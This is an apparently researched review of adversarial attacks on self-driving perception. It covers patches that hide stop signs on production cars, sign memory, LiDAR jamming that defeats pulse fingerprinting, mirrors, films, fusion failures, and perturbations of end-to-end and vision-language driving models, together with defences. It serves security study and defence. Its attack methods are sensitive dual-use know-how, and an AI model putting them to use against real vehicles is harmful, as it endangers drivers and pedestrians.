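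Whether the car committed violations depended on how hard it braked. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, the FTE attack against YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², it crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving platform. At this gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop. Between 35 and 40 metres from the sign, YOLOv5 detected the plain sign in about a quarter of frames and the altered sign in none.

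### An attack built around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues used these findings to redesign the attacks. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns over sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, but a moving camera does not record all sizes equally often. The sign's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². A sign 20 pixels wide appears in about four times as many frames as one 40 pixels wide. They weighted the sizes by how often each would appear, and left out distances shorter than the braking distance and distances at which the detector could not find even an unaltered sign.

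The redesigned attacks made the simulated car cross the line in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and speed, and raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Model-level success increased much less. For FTE on YOLOv5, it rose from 41.0% to 62.3% overall, but within the distances that matter for braking it more than doubled, from 26.6% to 57.4%.

Older attacks did have system-level effects in another scenario, in which a pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a published adversarial pattern. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

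The simulation may understate the danger because it dropped each detection independently. Real misses tend to come in streaks, since light and viewing angle change gradually, and it takes a streak of misses to delete a track. But the simulation also favoured the attacker, who had tailored each redesigned pattern to the detector under test.

### Three attacks on four production cars

The software in production cars is secret, so an attacker usually has to rely on transfer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. All four came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers call them C1 to C4 and, by agreement with the manufacturers, do not reveal which is which.

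The team chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks that earlier papers had shown to transfer between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them and compared their success rates with the published ones. RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points, while the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, against 60.5% for the original. The team optimised one version of each attack on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. Of the cars, C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, and testing six patterns on each gives 30 combinations.

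The researchers tested the cars on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove towards the altered sign three times, from about 50 metres away at 5 miles per hour. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not display a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. The tests therefore show what the cars recognised, but not whether they would have braked.

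Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

| Car | Signs tested | Keeps signs in memory | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
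| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns were the RP2 version made with Faster R-CNN and the SIB version made with YOLOv5. Published transfer rates were a poor guide to this outcome. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one of its patterns fooled C2 every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had fooled an unidentified production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

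The model-level rate of 51.6% is per frame and the new rate of 6.67% is per whole approach to a sign, so the two can't be compared directly. Three runs are also too few to show that an attack never works, because an attack that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

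### Sign memory

The researchers also found that some of the cars store signs for much longer than ordinary trackers, which hold an object for three seconds at most. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute, and cleared it only after passing the spot. C1 never kept it.

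This memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Divide the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fⱼ be the probability that the attack succeeds at moment j. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, the probabilities are

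hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

If an approach has ten moments, a hiding attack must work at all ten, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack has to work at least once, so one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches.

The assumption of independence is probably inaccurate, because neighbouring moments have the same light, the same printed pattern and nearly the same angle. In the extreme case where all ten moments have the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%, as if there were only one moment. Real approaches probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

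The number of moments also depends on speed. If storing a sign takes one second, a 50-metre approach has about 22 moments at 5 miles per hour but about three at 35. By the same formula, a hiding attack with 90% success at each moment would succeed in 10% of the slow approaches and 73% of the fast ones. The slow tests on the parking structure may therefore have made hiding look harder than it would be on a road.

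Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formulas to printed stop signs that they had measured outdoors with research detectors, averaging over road speeds and over storage times of up to one second. White-box RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but, by their calculation, in only 6.6% of approaches, largely because it worked in just 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. When the three attacks were transferred to six other detectors, the average hiding rate fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of approaches. SIB can either hide a sign or make a false one appear. Its estimated success rate for hiding was 45.1% in the white-box setting and 12.4% under transfer, compared with 87.6% and 64.2% for appearing. These rates are calculated, and the team did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, but the posters of Ma and colleagues, which made two production cars display false signs, suggest that such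 attacks can work in practice.

### Whether memory explains the low success rate

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked on the production cars, but the results from the four cars do not support it as the whole explanation. C2 had sign memory and was the only car the attacks fooled. C1 had no sign memory, which should have made hiding a sign easier, yet all six stop-sign patterns failed on it.

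The scoring may have removed some of C1's disadvantage. If a brief display anywhere on the approach counted as a failed attack, the attack had to succeed throughout the approach, even on a car that stores nothing. But then memory would have made little difference to the stop-sign results.

A simpler explanation for C1 is poor transfer, meaning the patterns may never have fooled its detector. The type of sign may also matter, since both successes involved stop signs and all 18 combinations with speed limit signs failed. Maps cannot explain the failures, because no map would have included signs that the researchers had just put up on a roof. The sample of four cars, one of which lacked the memory, is too small to separate these causes. A better test would switch the memory on and off in the same car, but that would require a manufacturer's cooperation.

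### Earlier tests on production cars

Researchers had fooled individual production cars before. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined a Tesla Model S. The team first tried to make the car's software lose a lane marking, but this worked only with patches around the line that the team considered too conspicuous for a driver to miss. Creating a false lane was much easier. A few small stickers on the road at an intersection led the car, while it was steering itself, towards the lane for oncoming traffic. This resembles the difference between hiding and appearing attacks on signs, but here the cause was how well the lane detector coped with damaged markings, not memory.

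The planning stage also failed to correct the false lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab concluded that the car had based its steering decision on camera data alone, and argued that the car should have detected that the lane led into oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so. The published account gives no success rate.

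In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported a test on two 2016 Teslas with an older Mobileye camera system. Its researchers began with four stickers optimised on their own classifier, then removed stickers until they found that a short strip of black tape on the "3" was enough to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. When the driver switched on the cruise control, which could adopt the displayed limit, the car began to accelerate. The researcher at the wheel braked well before it reached 85.

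The tape makes the car read one sign as another, so the effect of any sign memory would depend on its design. If each new reading replaces the previous one, the last reading before the car passes the sign decides the outcome, but if the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. McAfee's result also shows that a physical attack may not need optimisation. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited and called the work as a whole "highly academic".

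### Tests on moving vehicles in 2026

More recent work has moved from simulation to real vehicles, but it mostly assumes the attacker already has access to the software. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran closed-loop tests on small robot cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack in each run. Overwriting the steering command after the model produced it changed the steering by 0.72 on the platform's scale. Projected gradient descent on the camera images changed it by 0.42, and false lane lines from a projector changed it by 0.27.

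Only the projector attack worked from outside the software, and it shows that a false marking can steer a simple camera-guided vehicle. The gradient attack is harder to interpret. It began by changing each value at random, within a limit of more than a fifth of the full brightness range. Its ten steps could then move each value by at most a tenth of that limit in total, so much of the perturbation may have been noise. The attack also ran on the car's own computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, which could have disturbed the steering.

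Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used a full-size Audi Q8. Their models predicted the car's path from 97 numbers describing its own motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. Without an attack, the predicted end point was less than 10 centimetres off. One-step attacks moved it by about 2 to 3 metres, and projected gradient descent moved it by 5 to 8 metres. The predictions did not control the car, so this was not a closed-loop test.

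The attack altered the numbers directly, as if someone had already compromised the perception software. It allowed the same change of 0.05 to every number, regardless of its unit. For a distance in metres, that is only 5 centimetres, but if the model measures lane curvature per metre, as is usual, it turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The experiment shows that the later stages of a driving system can amplify errors as well as correct them, but not that a sticker on a sign could produce the necessary errors.

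### Crashes and recalls

None of these studies or company accounts attributes a crash or recall to a deliberate perturbation. According to Fortune (2020), nobody was hurt in McAfee's test, and McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. Tesla said in its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. The public AI Incident Database includes the lab's announcement, which describes a demonstration, not an accident.

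This evidence is limited because it comes from researchers and manufacturers, not from a search of crash and recall records, and Tesla's statement covers only one company up to 2019. An attack could also go unrecognised if someone removed the sticker or poster before investigators arrived. The absence of a known case suggests that such attacks are rare or rarely succeed on the road, but does not prove that none has happened.

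A car may miss a stop sign behind a branch or read a worn "3" as an "8" without any attack, so a perception failure alone is not evidence of one. To attribute a crash to an attack, investigators would need evidence that someone altered the scene on purpose and that the alteration caused the perception failure.

Manufacturers have to prepare for missing or misleading signs even without attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that signs blow over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that handles a missing stop sign safely will also be safer when an attacker hides one. Crowd-sourced maps are one backup for the camera, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune. A map can show that a junction needs a stop even when the detector finds no sign, but it protects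 less well against false signs if the car has to obey temporary signs that are not on the map.

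## LiDAR and sensor fusion

Maps cannot show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, so the camera's usual backup for such obstacles is a second kind of sensor, most often LiDAR. Stickers and paint change an object's colours but not its shape, so they barely affect a LiDAR measurement. A person whose shirt fools the camera still reflects laser light. LiDAR helps little with a misread sign, because it measures lettering poorly. Attackers can also target the LiDAR itself, and the car then needs a way to decide which sensor is right.

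### How LiDAR locates an object

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo returns after time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance is

Z = c · t / 2.

The calculation divides by two because the laser pulse travels to the object and back. An echo from 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 1.5 metres. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions.

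*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that most driving software condenses LiDAR data before detecting objects, because the sensor can deliver millions of points per second. The software divides the space around the car into cells and summarises the points in each one, for example by their average height and the strength of their echoes. Many industrial systems flatten the cells into a bird's-eye view to save time. A neural network then turns the summaries into 3D boxes around objects. The network has learned which patterns of points usually mean "car" or "pedestrian", so an attacker can mislead it by adding, removing or moving points.

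### False laser returns

A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from another laser pulse of the same wavelength. Spoofing attacks exploit this by sending false pulses to the sensor. If a stronger false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds before the true echo, the sensor places the point 15 metres too close.

In an appearing attack, the false points have to form a convincing shape, so the attacker has to detect the LiDAR's pulses, predict where it will scan next and time each false pulse to match. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers could draw any pattern this way, but nearly all of them had tested only the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured nine LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023, presented at NDSS in 2024). With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, compared with about 200 in earlier work, and drew recognisable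 cars and people. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine on which an attacker could draw a chosen pattern.

A hiding attack needs less precision and no knowledge of the scan pattern. The attacker jams the LiDAR by firing pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so that false returns drown out the true echoes and scatter the points at random. According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, this can remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars.

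### How much newer LiDARs help

Some newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses. Manufacturers introduced this feature to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, and it also prevents attackers from predicting when each pulse will leave. This defeats attacks that depend on synchronisation, including those that create false objects, but not jamming.

Pulse fingerprinting does hinder jamming. The LiDAR sends its pulses in pairs, varies the interval between the two, and accepts an echo only if the interval matches. Jamming pulses get through only when two of them happen to have the right spacing. If the LiDAR tolerates a timing error of Tₜ and the attacker's pulses are Tₐ apart, the chance of success is roughly

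min(1, Tₜ / Tₐ).

If the fingerprint check's timing tolerance is one tenth of the interval between the attacker's pulses, about 10% of attempts succeed. In the nine-LiDAR study, jamming succeeded 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting. Firing faster raises the success rate but overheats the laser and weakens its pulses.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues got around this by firing at the highest rate only while the LiDAR scanned the object they wanted to hide. On two LiDARs with fingerprinting, ordinary jamming removed at most about 20% of the points. Within a 20-degree angle, the new method removed 100% on one and 96% on the other. At 60 degrees, it removed 90% and 38%. A third LiDAR's fingerprint was so simple that ordinary jamming defeated it.

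Fingerprinting makes the attack harder and can limit how much of the scene an attacker hides, but it does not prevent the attack. Adding more pulses would make the fingerprint more complex, but doubling their number would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and using weaker pulses to compensate would shorten the sensor's range.

### Tests at driving speed

Most earlier spoofing tests used stationary sensors, and none involved a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks a LiDAR by the infrared light the LiDAR emits and aims at it automatically. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack started when the car was about 110 metres from the device. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two LiDARs. One was attacked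 with ordinary jamming, and the other, which has fingerprinting, was attacked with the new method. The "detected" columns show how often the software found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary jamming: detected without attack | Ordinary jamming: attack success | Fingerprinting LiDAR: detected without attack | Fingerprinting LiDAR: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
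| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The software reliably detected the pedestrian when there was no attack, but under ordinary jamming it almost never did until the car was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus 17 metres for each second of reaction time.

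The results for the fingerprinting LiDAR are harder to interpret at short range. Between 20 and 30 metres the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the software also missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames without an attack, so the attack may have added nothing. Beyond 50 metres the attack's effect is clear. The two LiDARs also used different detection software, so the difference in their results does not measure the effect of fingerprinting alone.

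The researchers then ran closed-loop tests on a small driverless vehicle controlled by Autoware. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but it hit the car when the LiDAR was jammed. At 15 km/h, a false wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped throughout the attack. These tests used an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. The vehicle found obstacles by grouping nearby points with a conventional algorithm rather than a learned model, and it had no camera that could have contradicted the LiDAR. The tests show that missing points can cause a crash, but they don't show whether sensor fusion would prevent it.

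### Deceptive objects and mirrors

An attacker can fool LiDAR without firing a laser by changing what the sensor's own pulses hit. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes a specially shaped object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the car from LiDAR detection 80% of the time. The LiDAR still recorded points from the car, but the added object changed how the learned model interpreted them.

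Detectors also respond to shadows, the empty areas behind objects where laser pulses cannot reach. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows with materials that LiDAR measures poorly. In simulation, the attack succeeded every time against several models at distances between 11 and 21 metres.

A mirror can hide a real obstacle by deflecting the LiDAR's pulses, or create a false one by sending back the echo of an object elsewhere. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, includes a study of mirrors by Yahia, Alla and colleagues. They traced the false points through a complete Autoware vehicle and found that these points could trigger emergency braking. A mirror of 0.18 square metres was enough to produce false detections of a vehicle. Fingerprinting should not help, because the returning light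 is the LiDAR's own.

### Film over the sensor

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented a different attack at the same conference in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which won a best paper award. The attacker covers a LiDAR or camera with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle, so the sensor receives light from a slightly different direction than the software assumes. The attack requires physical access to the car but no laser or knowledge of the model.

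A 20-degree shift would make an obstacle 20 metres straight ahead appear almost 7 metres to one side, or about two lanes over. The researchers tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. According to the USENIX abstract, shifts of 20 degrees seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and LiDAR-based estimates of the car's own movement, and could steer the car into the opposite lane.

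The film hardly reduced the object detector's confidence, even though the objects appeared in the wrong place. A check for low confidence alone would therefore miss the attack. Comparing the camera with the LiDAR has a better chance of detecting it if the film covers only one of them, because the two would then give different directions for every object. If the same film covered both, their errors could match. Calipari and colleagues suggest looking for optical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense.

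### When the sensors disagree

In late fusion, the software detects objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data, then merges the two lists. Some systems merge them with a neural network, while others, including the open-source versions of Apollo and Autoware that Cao and colleagues studied, use written rules to match objects and decide which sensor takes priority. Early fusion combines the data before there is a final list of objects from either sensor, usually inside a neural network. It can be more accurate because the network can use faint evidence from both sensors. But no written rule specifies what should happen when the sensors disagree. The result depends on the network's training, so engineers have to find it by testing.

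With late fusion, the consequences of a rule are easier to calculate. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses a real one only when both sensors do, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. But it also brakes for a false alarm from either sensor, which happens in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of empty scenes. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it misses 1.99% of real obstacles and brakes in 0.01% of empty scenes.

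The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Heavy rain can weaken both sensors at once, and so can a low, dark object that is hard to see and reflects little laser light. Let m be each sensor's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both sensors. The chance that both miss is then approximately

βm + ((1 − β)m)².

With m = 1% and β = 20%, this comes to 0.21%, about twenty times the rate for independent errors, even though each sensor is as reliable as before.

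| Rule for braking | Misses, independent errors | Misses, 20% shared | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.21% | 1.99% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 1.99% | 1.79% | 0.01% |

An attacker can cause sensor errors deliberately. If jamming hides every obstacle from the LiDAR, a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses only the 1% that the camera misses, while a car that brakes only when both sensors detect one misses every obstacle. In an appearing attack, which makes the LiDAR report obstacles that aren't there, the first car brakes every time, and the second brakes only in the 1% of cases in which the camera also reports a false obstacle. No fixed rule protects against both kinds of attack, so a designer has to weigh the danger of a collision against that of unnecessary braking.

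An attacker may also be able to feed one sensor false data that is consistent with the other's. A camera detects a car's direction well but its distance poorly, as the stereo-camera attacks also showed. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which exploits this by placing false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real car. Both sensors then report a car in the same direction, but the LiDAR puts it at the wrong distance. The attack worked on six types of design, including both LiDAR-only and fusion systems, and required no knowledge of their internals. The attacker must still control where the false points appear, which randomised timing makes difficult.

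### One object against both sensors

Cao and colleagues changed the shape of an ordinary object to try to deceive the camera and LiDAR at the same time. They chose shape because a sticker would not work on the LiDAR and a laser had not been shown to fool camera models. Changing the shape alters both the pixels in the image and the positions of the laser points, so one 3D-printed object can attack both sensors and the attacker doesn't have to coordinate two devices.

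Cao and colleagues started with a digital model of an object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its surface until the fusion system no longer detected it. To do this, they simulated how each candidate shape would look to both sensors and calculated the gradient through the simulation. The LiDAR cells made this difficult because a point is either inside a cell or outside it. A tiny change in shape usually leaves the cell's contents unchanged, while a slightly larger one changes them abruptly, so there is no useful gradient to follow. The researchers therefore replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation.

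The researchers tested the white-box attack on the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware, using three types of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each. The objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. Objects used on a fusion system other than the one they were designed for still succeeded about 75% of the time. In a user study, the objects did not look suspicious from a driver's viewpoint, and the altered cone could be mistaken for a worn or damaged one.

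In the physical tests, a LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both a camera and a LiDAR, the attack had success rates of 85–90% over 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The collisions occurred only in simulation, and the full-size physical test covered only the LiDAR. The results still undermine the main argument for fusion as a defence, that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes separate, coordinated attacks on the camera and LiDAR, meant to make both report an object that isn't there rather than miss a real one.

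### Cross-checks and recovery

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues call sensor fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense", partly because highly automated cars rely so heavily on LiDAR. Extra LiDARs may add little protection, since manufacturers avoid overlapping scans, which would interfere with each other, and an attacker could use several devices. But their crash test had no camera, so it doesn't show how much a different kind of sensor would have helped. Radar, for instance, might still detect Cao's cone because nobody designed its shape to evade radar, although plastic reflects radio waves weakly.

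Detecting jamming should be easier than recovering the pedestrian it hides. Jamming leaves a distinctive random scatter of points, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect software to recognise by measuring its disorder, so that the car can at least slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the finished point cloud no longer contains enough structure to recover what was hidden, and proposes using the full light signal from before the sensor reduces it to points.

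Another approach is to compare the LiDAR with a sensor that does not use light. Many vehicles estimate their position by matching successive LiDAR scans, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that false returns can make this estimate drift, even in cities with plenty of landmarks. The paper's defence compares the estimate with the movement that the car's inertial sensors measure, and it detected the attacks and reduced the drift. A laser cannot alter the inertial measurements of acceleration and rotation, so the attack affects only the LiDAR estimate. However, inertial sensors cannot detect obstacles, so the comparison protects only the car's estimate of its own position.

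## Driving models that turn images and text into decisions

Some newer driving models take in camera images, sometimes with text, and output a driving decision, so an attacker can target the decision itself. These models don't produce the lists of objects or estimates of the car's position that a cross-check could compare.

### One network instead of a chain

An end-to-end model is a neural network that handles perception, prediction and planning together. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, write it as y = A(x), where x contains the readings from cameras, LiDAR and other sensors, and y contains the steering, throttle and brake commands. Many such models instead output a trajectory, a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller does the steering. Training adjusts the whole network at once, often to imitate recorded driving, so the numbers passed between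 its layers need not represent anything an engineer would recognise, such as a pedestrian or a lane.

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe it as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

The encoder f_v turns the image I into lists of numbers, and f_t does the same for the written instruction p. The language model f_l processes both together and writes the answer y, for example "brake". In DriveLM, a research system of this type, the model answers a series of questions about six camera images before it outputs an action. Vision-language-action models output the car's path as well as text. SimLingo, the target of the flower-shirt attack, is one of them.

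In a driving system built from separate modules, an attack that hides an object has to last until the tracker drops that object. An end-to-end model may have no tracker, and a white-box attacker can calculate directly how each pixel affects the steering. The defender may also have no object list to compare with LiDAR or a map. Sahu and colleagues point out that several published attack detectors need bounding boxes or class scores, which an end-to-end model may not supply. Developers can restore some of these protections by training the network to report objects alongside its decision, or by adding a separate controller that limits what the car may do.

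### Attacking steering and speed together

Most earlier attacks on end-to-end models targeted only the steering. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, target steering and speed with a single perturbation d that they add to every frame of a video. They look for the d that minimises

Σₙ Σᵢ aᵢ · (1/β) · exp(−kᵢ · [mᵢ(xₙ + d) − mᵢ(xₙ)] / β).

Here xₙ is frame n, mᵢ is the model's output for control i (steering or speed), and kᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on which way the attacker wants to push that output. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds. Each term shrinks as the output moves in the chosen direction, so frames whose outputs have barely moved contribute most to the loss.

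The weights aᵢ balance steering and speed in the attack. With fixed weights, the attack may concentrate on whichever output is easier to change, so UniAda adjusts the weights during the search. If the speed loss has fallen to 50% of its starting value and the steering loss only to 90%, the algorithm gives steering more weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested three research models on 14 short recorded videos, pushing each model to steer right and accelerate. They changed each pixel by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in simulated videos and 5 in real ones.

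| Model | Videos | Average steering error | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h |

The test on real videos used a different model, MotionTransformer, so the much smaller steering error does not show that real footage is harder to attack. MotionTransformer also uses optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, which the researchers left unaltered.

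Attacking steering alone shifted CILRS's steering angle by only 23.7°, less than attacking steering and speed together. Ignoring speed should allow at least as large a shift, so the search evidently does not always find the strongest perturbation. A better white-box attack might cause larger errors.

The tests used recorded video, so the model's decisions could not change the frames that followed. In a closed-loop test or a real car, swerving in response to one frame would change the view in the next. The attack also requires access to the model's internals and a way to alter the digital images inside the car. Perturbations made for CILRS transferred poorly to CILR, even though the two models are closely related.

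### Perturbations made by an image generator

UniAda keeps its perturbation hard to see by limiting the change to each pixel. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use an image generator instead. A flow-matching model learns how to move from random noise to a realistic picture. Their version learns the average velocity u of that movement, so it can make the journey in one step. The attacker first runs the generator backwards to find the noise z that corresponds to the original camera image, then adds one small perturbation to the noise and another to the velocity:

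z′ = (z + d₁) − (u + d₂).

A decoder turns z′ back into an image. Over 50 rounds, the attacker adjusts d₁ and d₂ to make the driving model's internal features differ as much as possible from those it produces for the original image. The lower part of the image, where the road usually is, counts three times as much as the rest. The resulting changes are smoother than the grain that pixel-by-pixel attacks often leave.

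Zeng and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because it needs the gradients of only the driving model's Transformer, a component that relates parts of an input to one another. They tested it on SimLingo and on TransFuser, which combines camera and LiDAR data. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. On recorded data, the attack succeeded 69–88% of the time against TransFuser and 86–87% of the time against SimLingo.

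They also claim that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. The transfer results give this claim limited support. Images made for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser 12.8% of the time. Images made for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but all six attacks they compared scored between 45% and 51% in that direction, including one that only recolours the image, so SimLingo may simply be sensitive to altered images.

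In closed-loop simulation on ten routes, Zeng and colleagues altered one frame in ten. SimLingo completed every route without the attack, but only 17.3% of each route on average with it. The one-step gradient attack, whose changes are far easier to see, let the car get further (42.3%) but caused more collisions, an average of 2.7 compared with 1.5. Under the recolouring attack, the car completed 0% because it never started moving. Low route completion can therefore result from crashes or from a car that stays still.

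The evidence that people would overlook the changes comes from image-similarity scores rather than tests with human viewers. In the closed-loop test, the altered images scored 0.956 on a scale where 1 means identical. Generating each image took about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, but with a camera recording 30 frames per second, even an attacker who altered only one frame in ten would need a new image every third of a second. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing printed patches in advance, but they did not test any.

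### Closed-loop tests and a detector

Sahu and colleagues studied attacks made without access to the driving model. They tested TransFuser and another end-to-end model, Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. One attack blurred the camera images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third digitally inserted faint "ghost" objects. The researchers simulated all three attacks and did not attack the other sensors.

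CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table shows the scores under the blur attack, with the simulator running at 20 frames per second.

| Frames blurred | TransFuser | Interfuser |
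|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Blurring fewer than two frames per second was enough to reduce TransFuser's score to 36, even though its LiDAR data were intact.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the model's commands. The same caution made Interfuser drive so slowly and stop so often that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

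The tests used only one route, so chance could explain many of the differences. TransFuser kept a perfect score under strong interference on every fourth frame, but scored 21.6 when the same interference hit every eleventh frame. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than under none. The pattern for blur is more consistent, but the exact scores might differ on other roads.

The paper's detector, also called AD², looks for inconsistencies in the images, so it needs no object list. It takes two successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares the cameras' views, and another compares the successive frames. The detector then labels the input as normal, blur, interference or ghost objects. The researchers trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test example correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds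 per decision.

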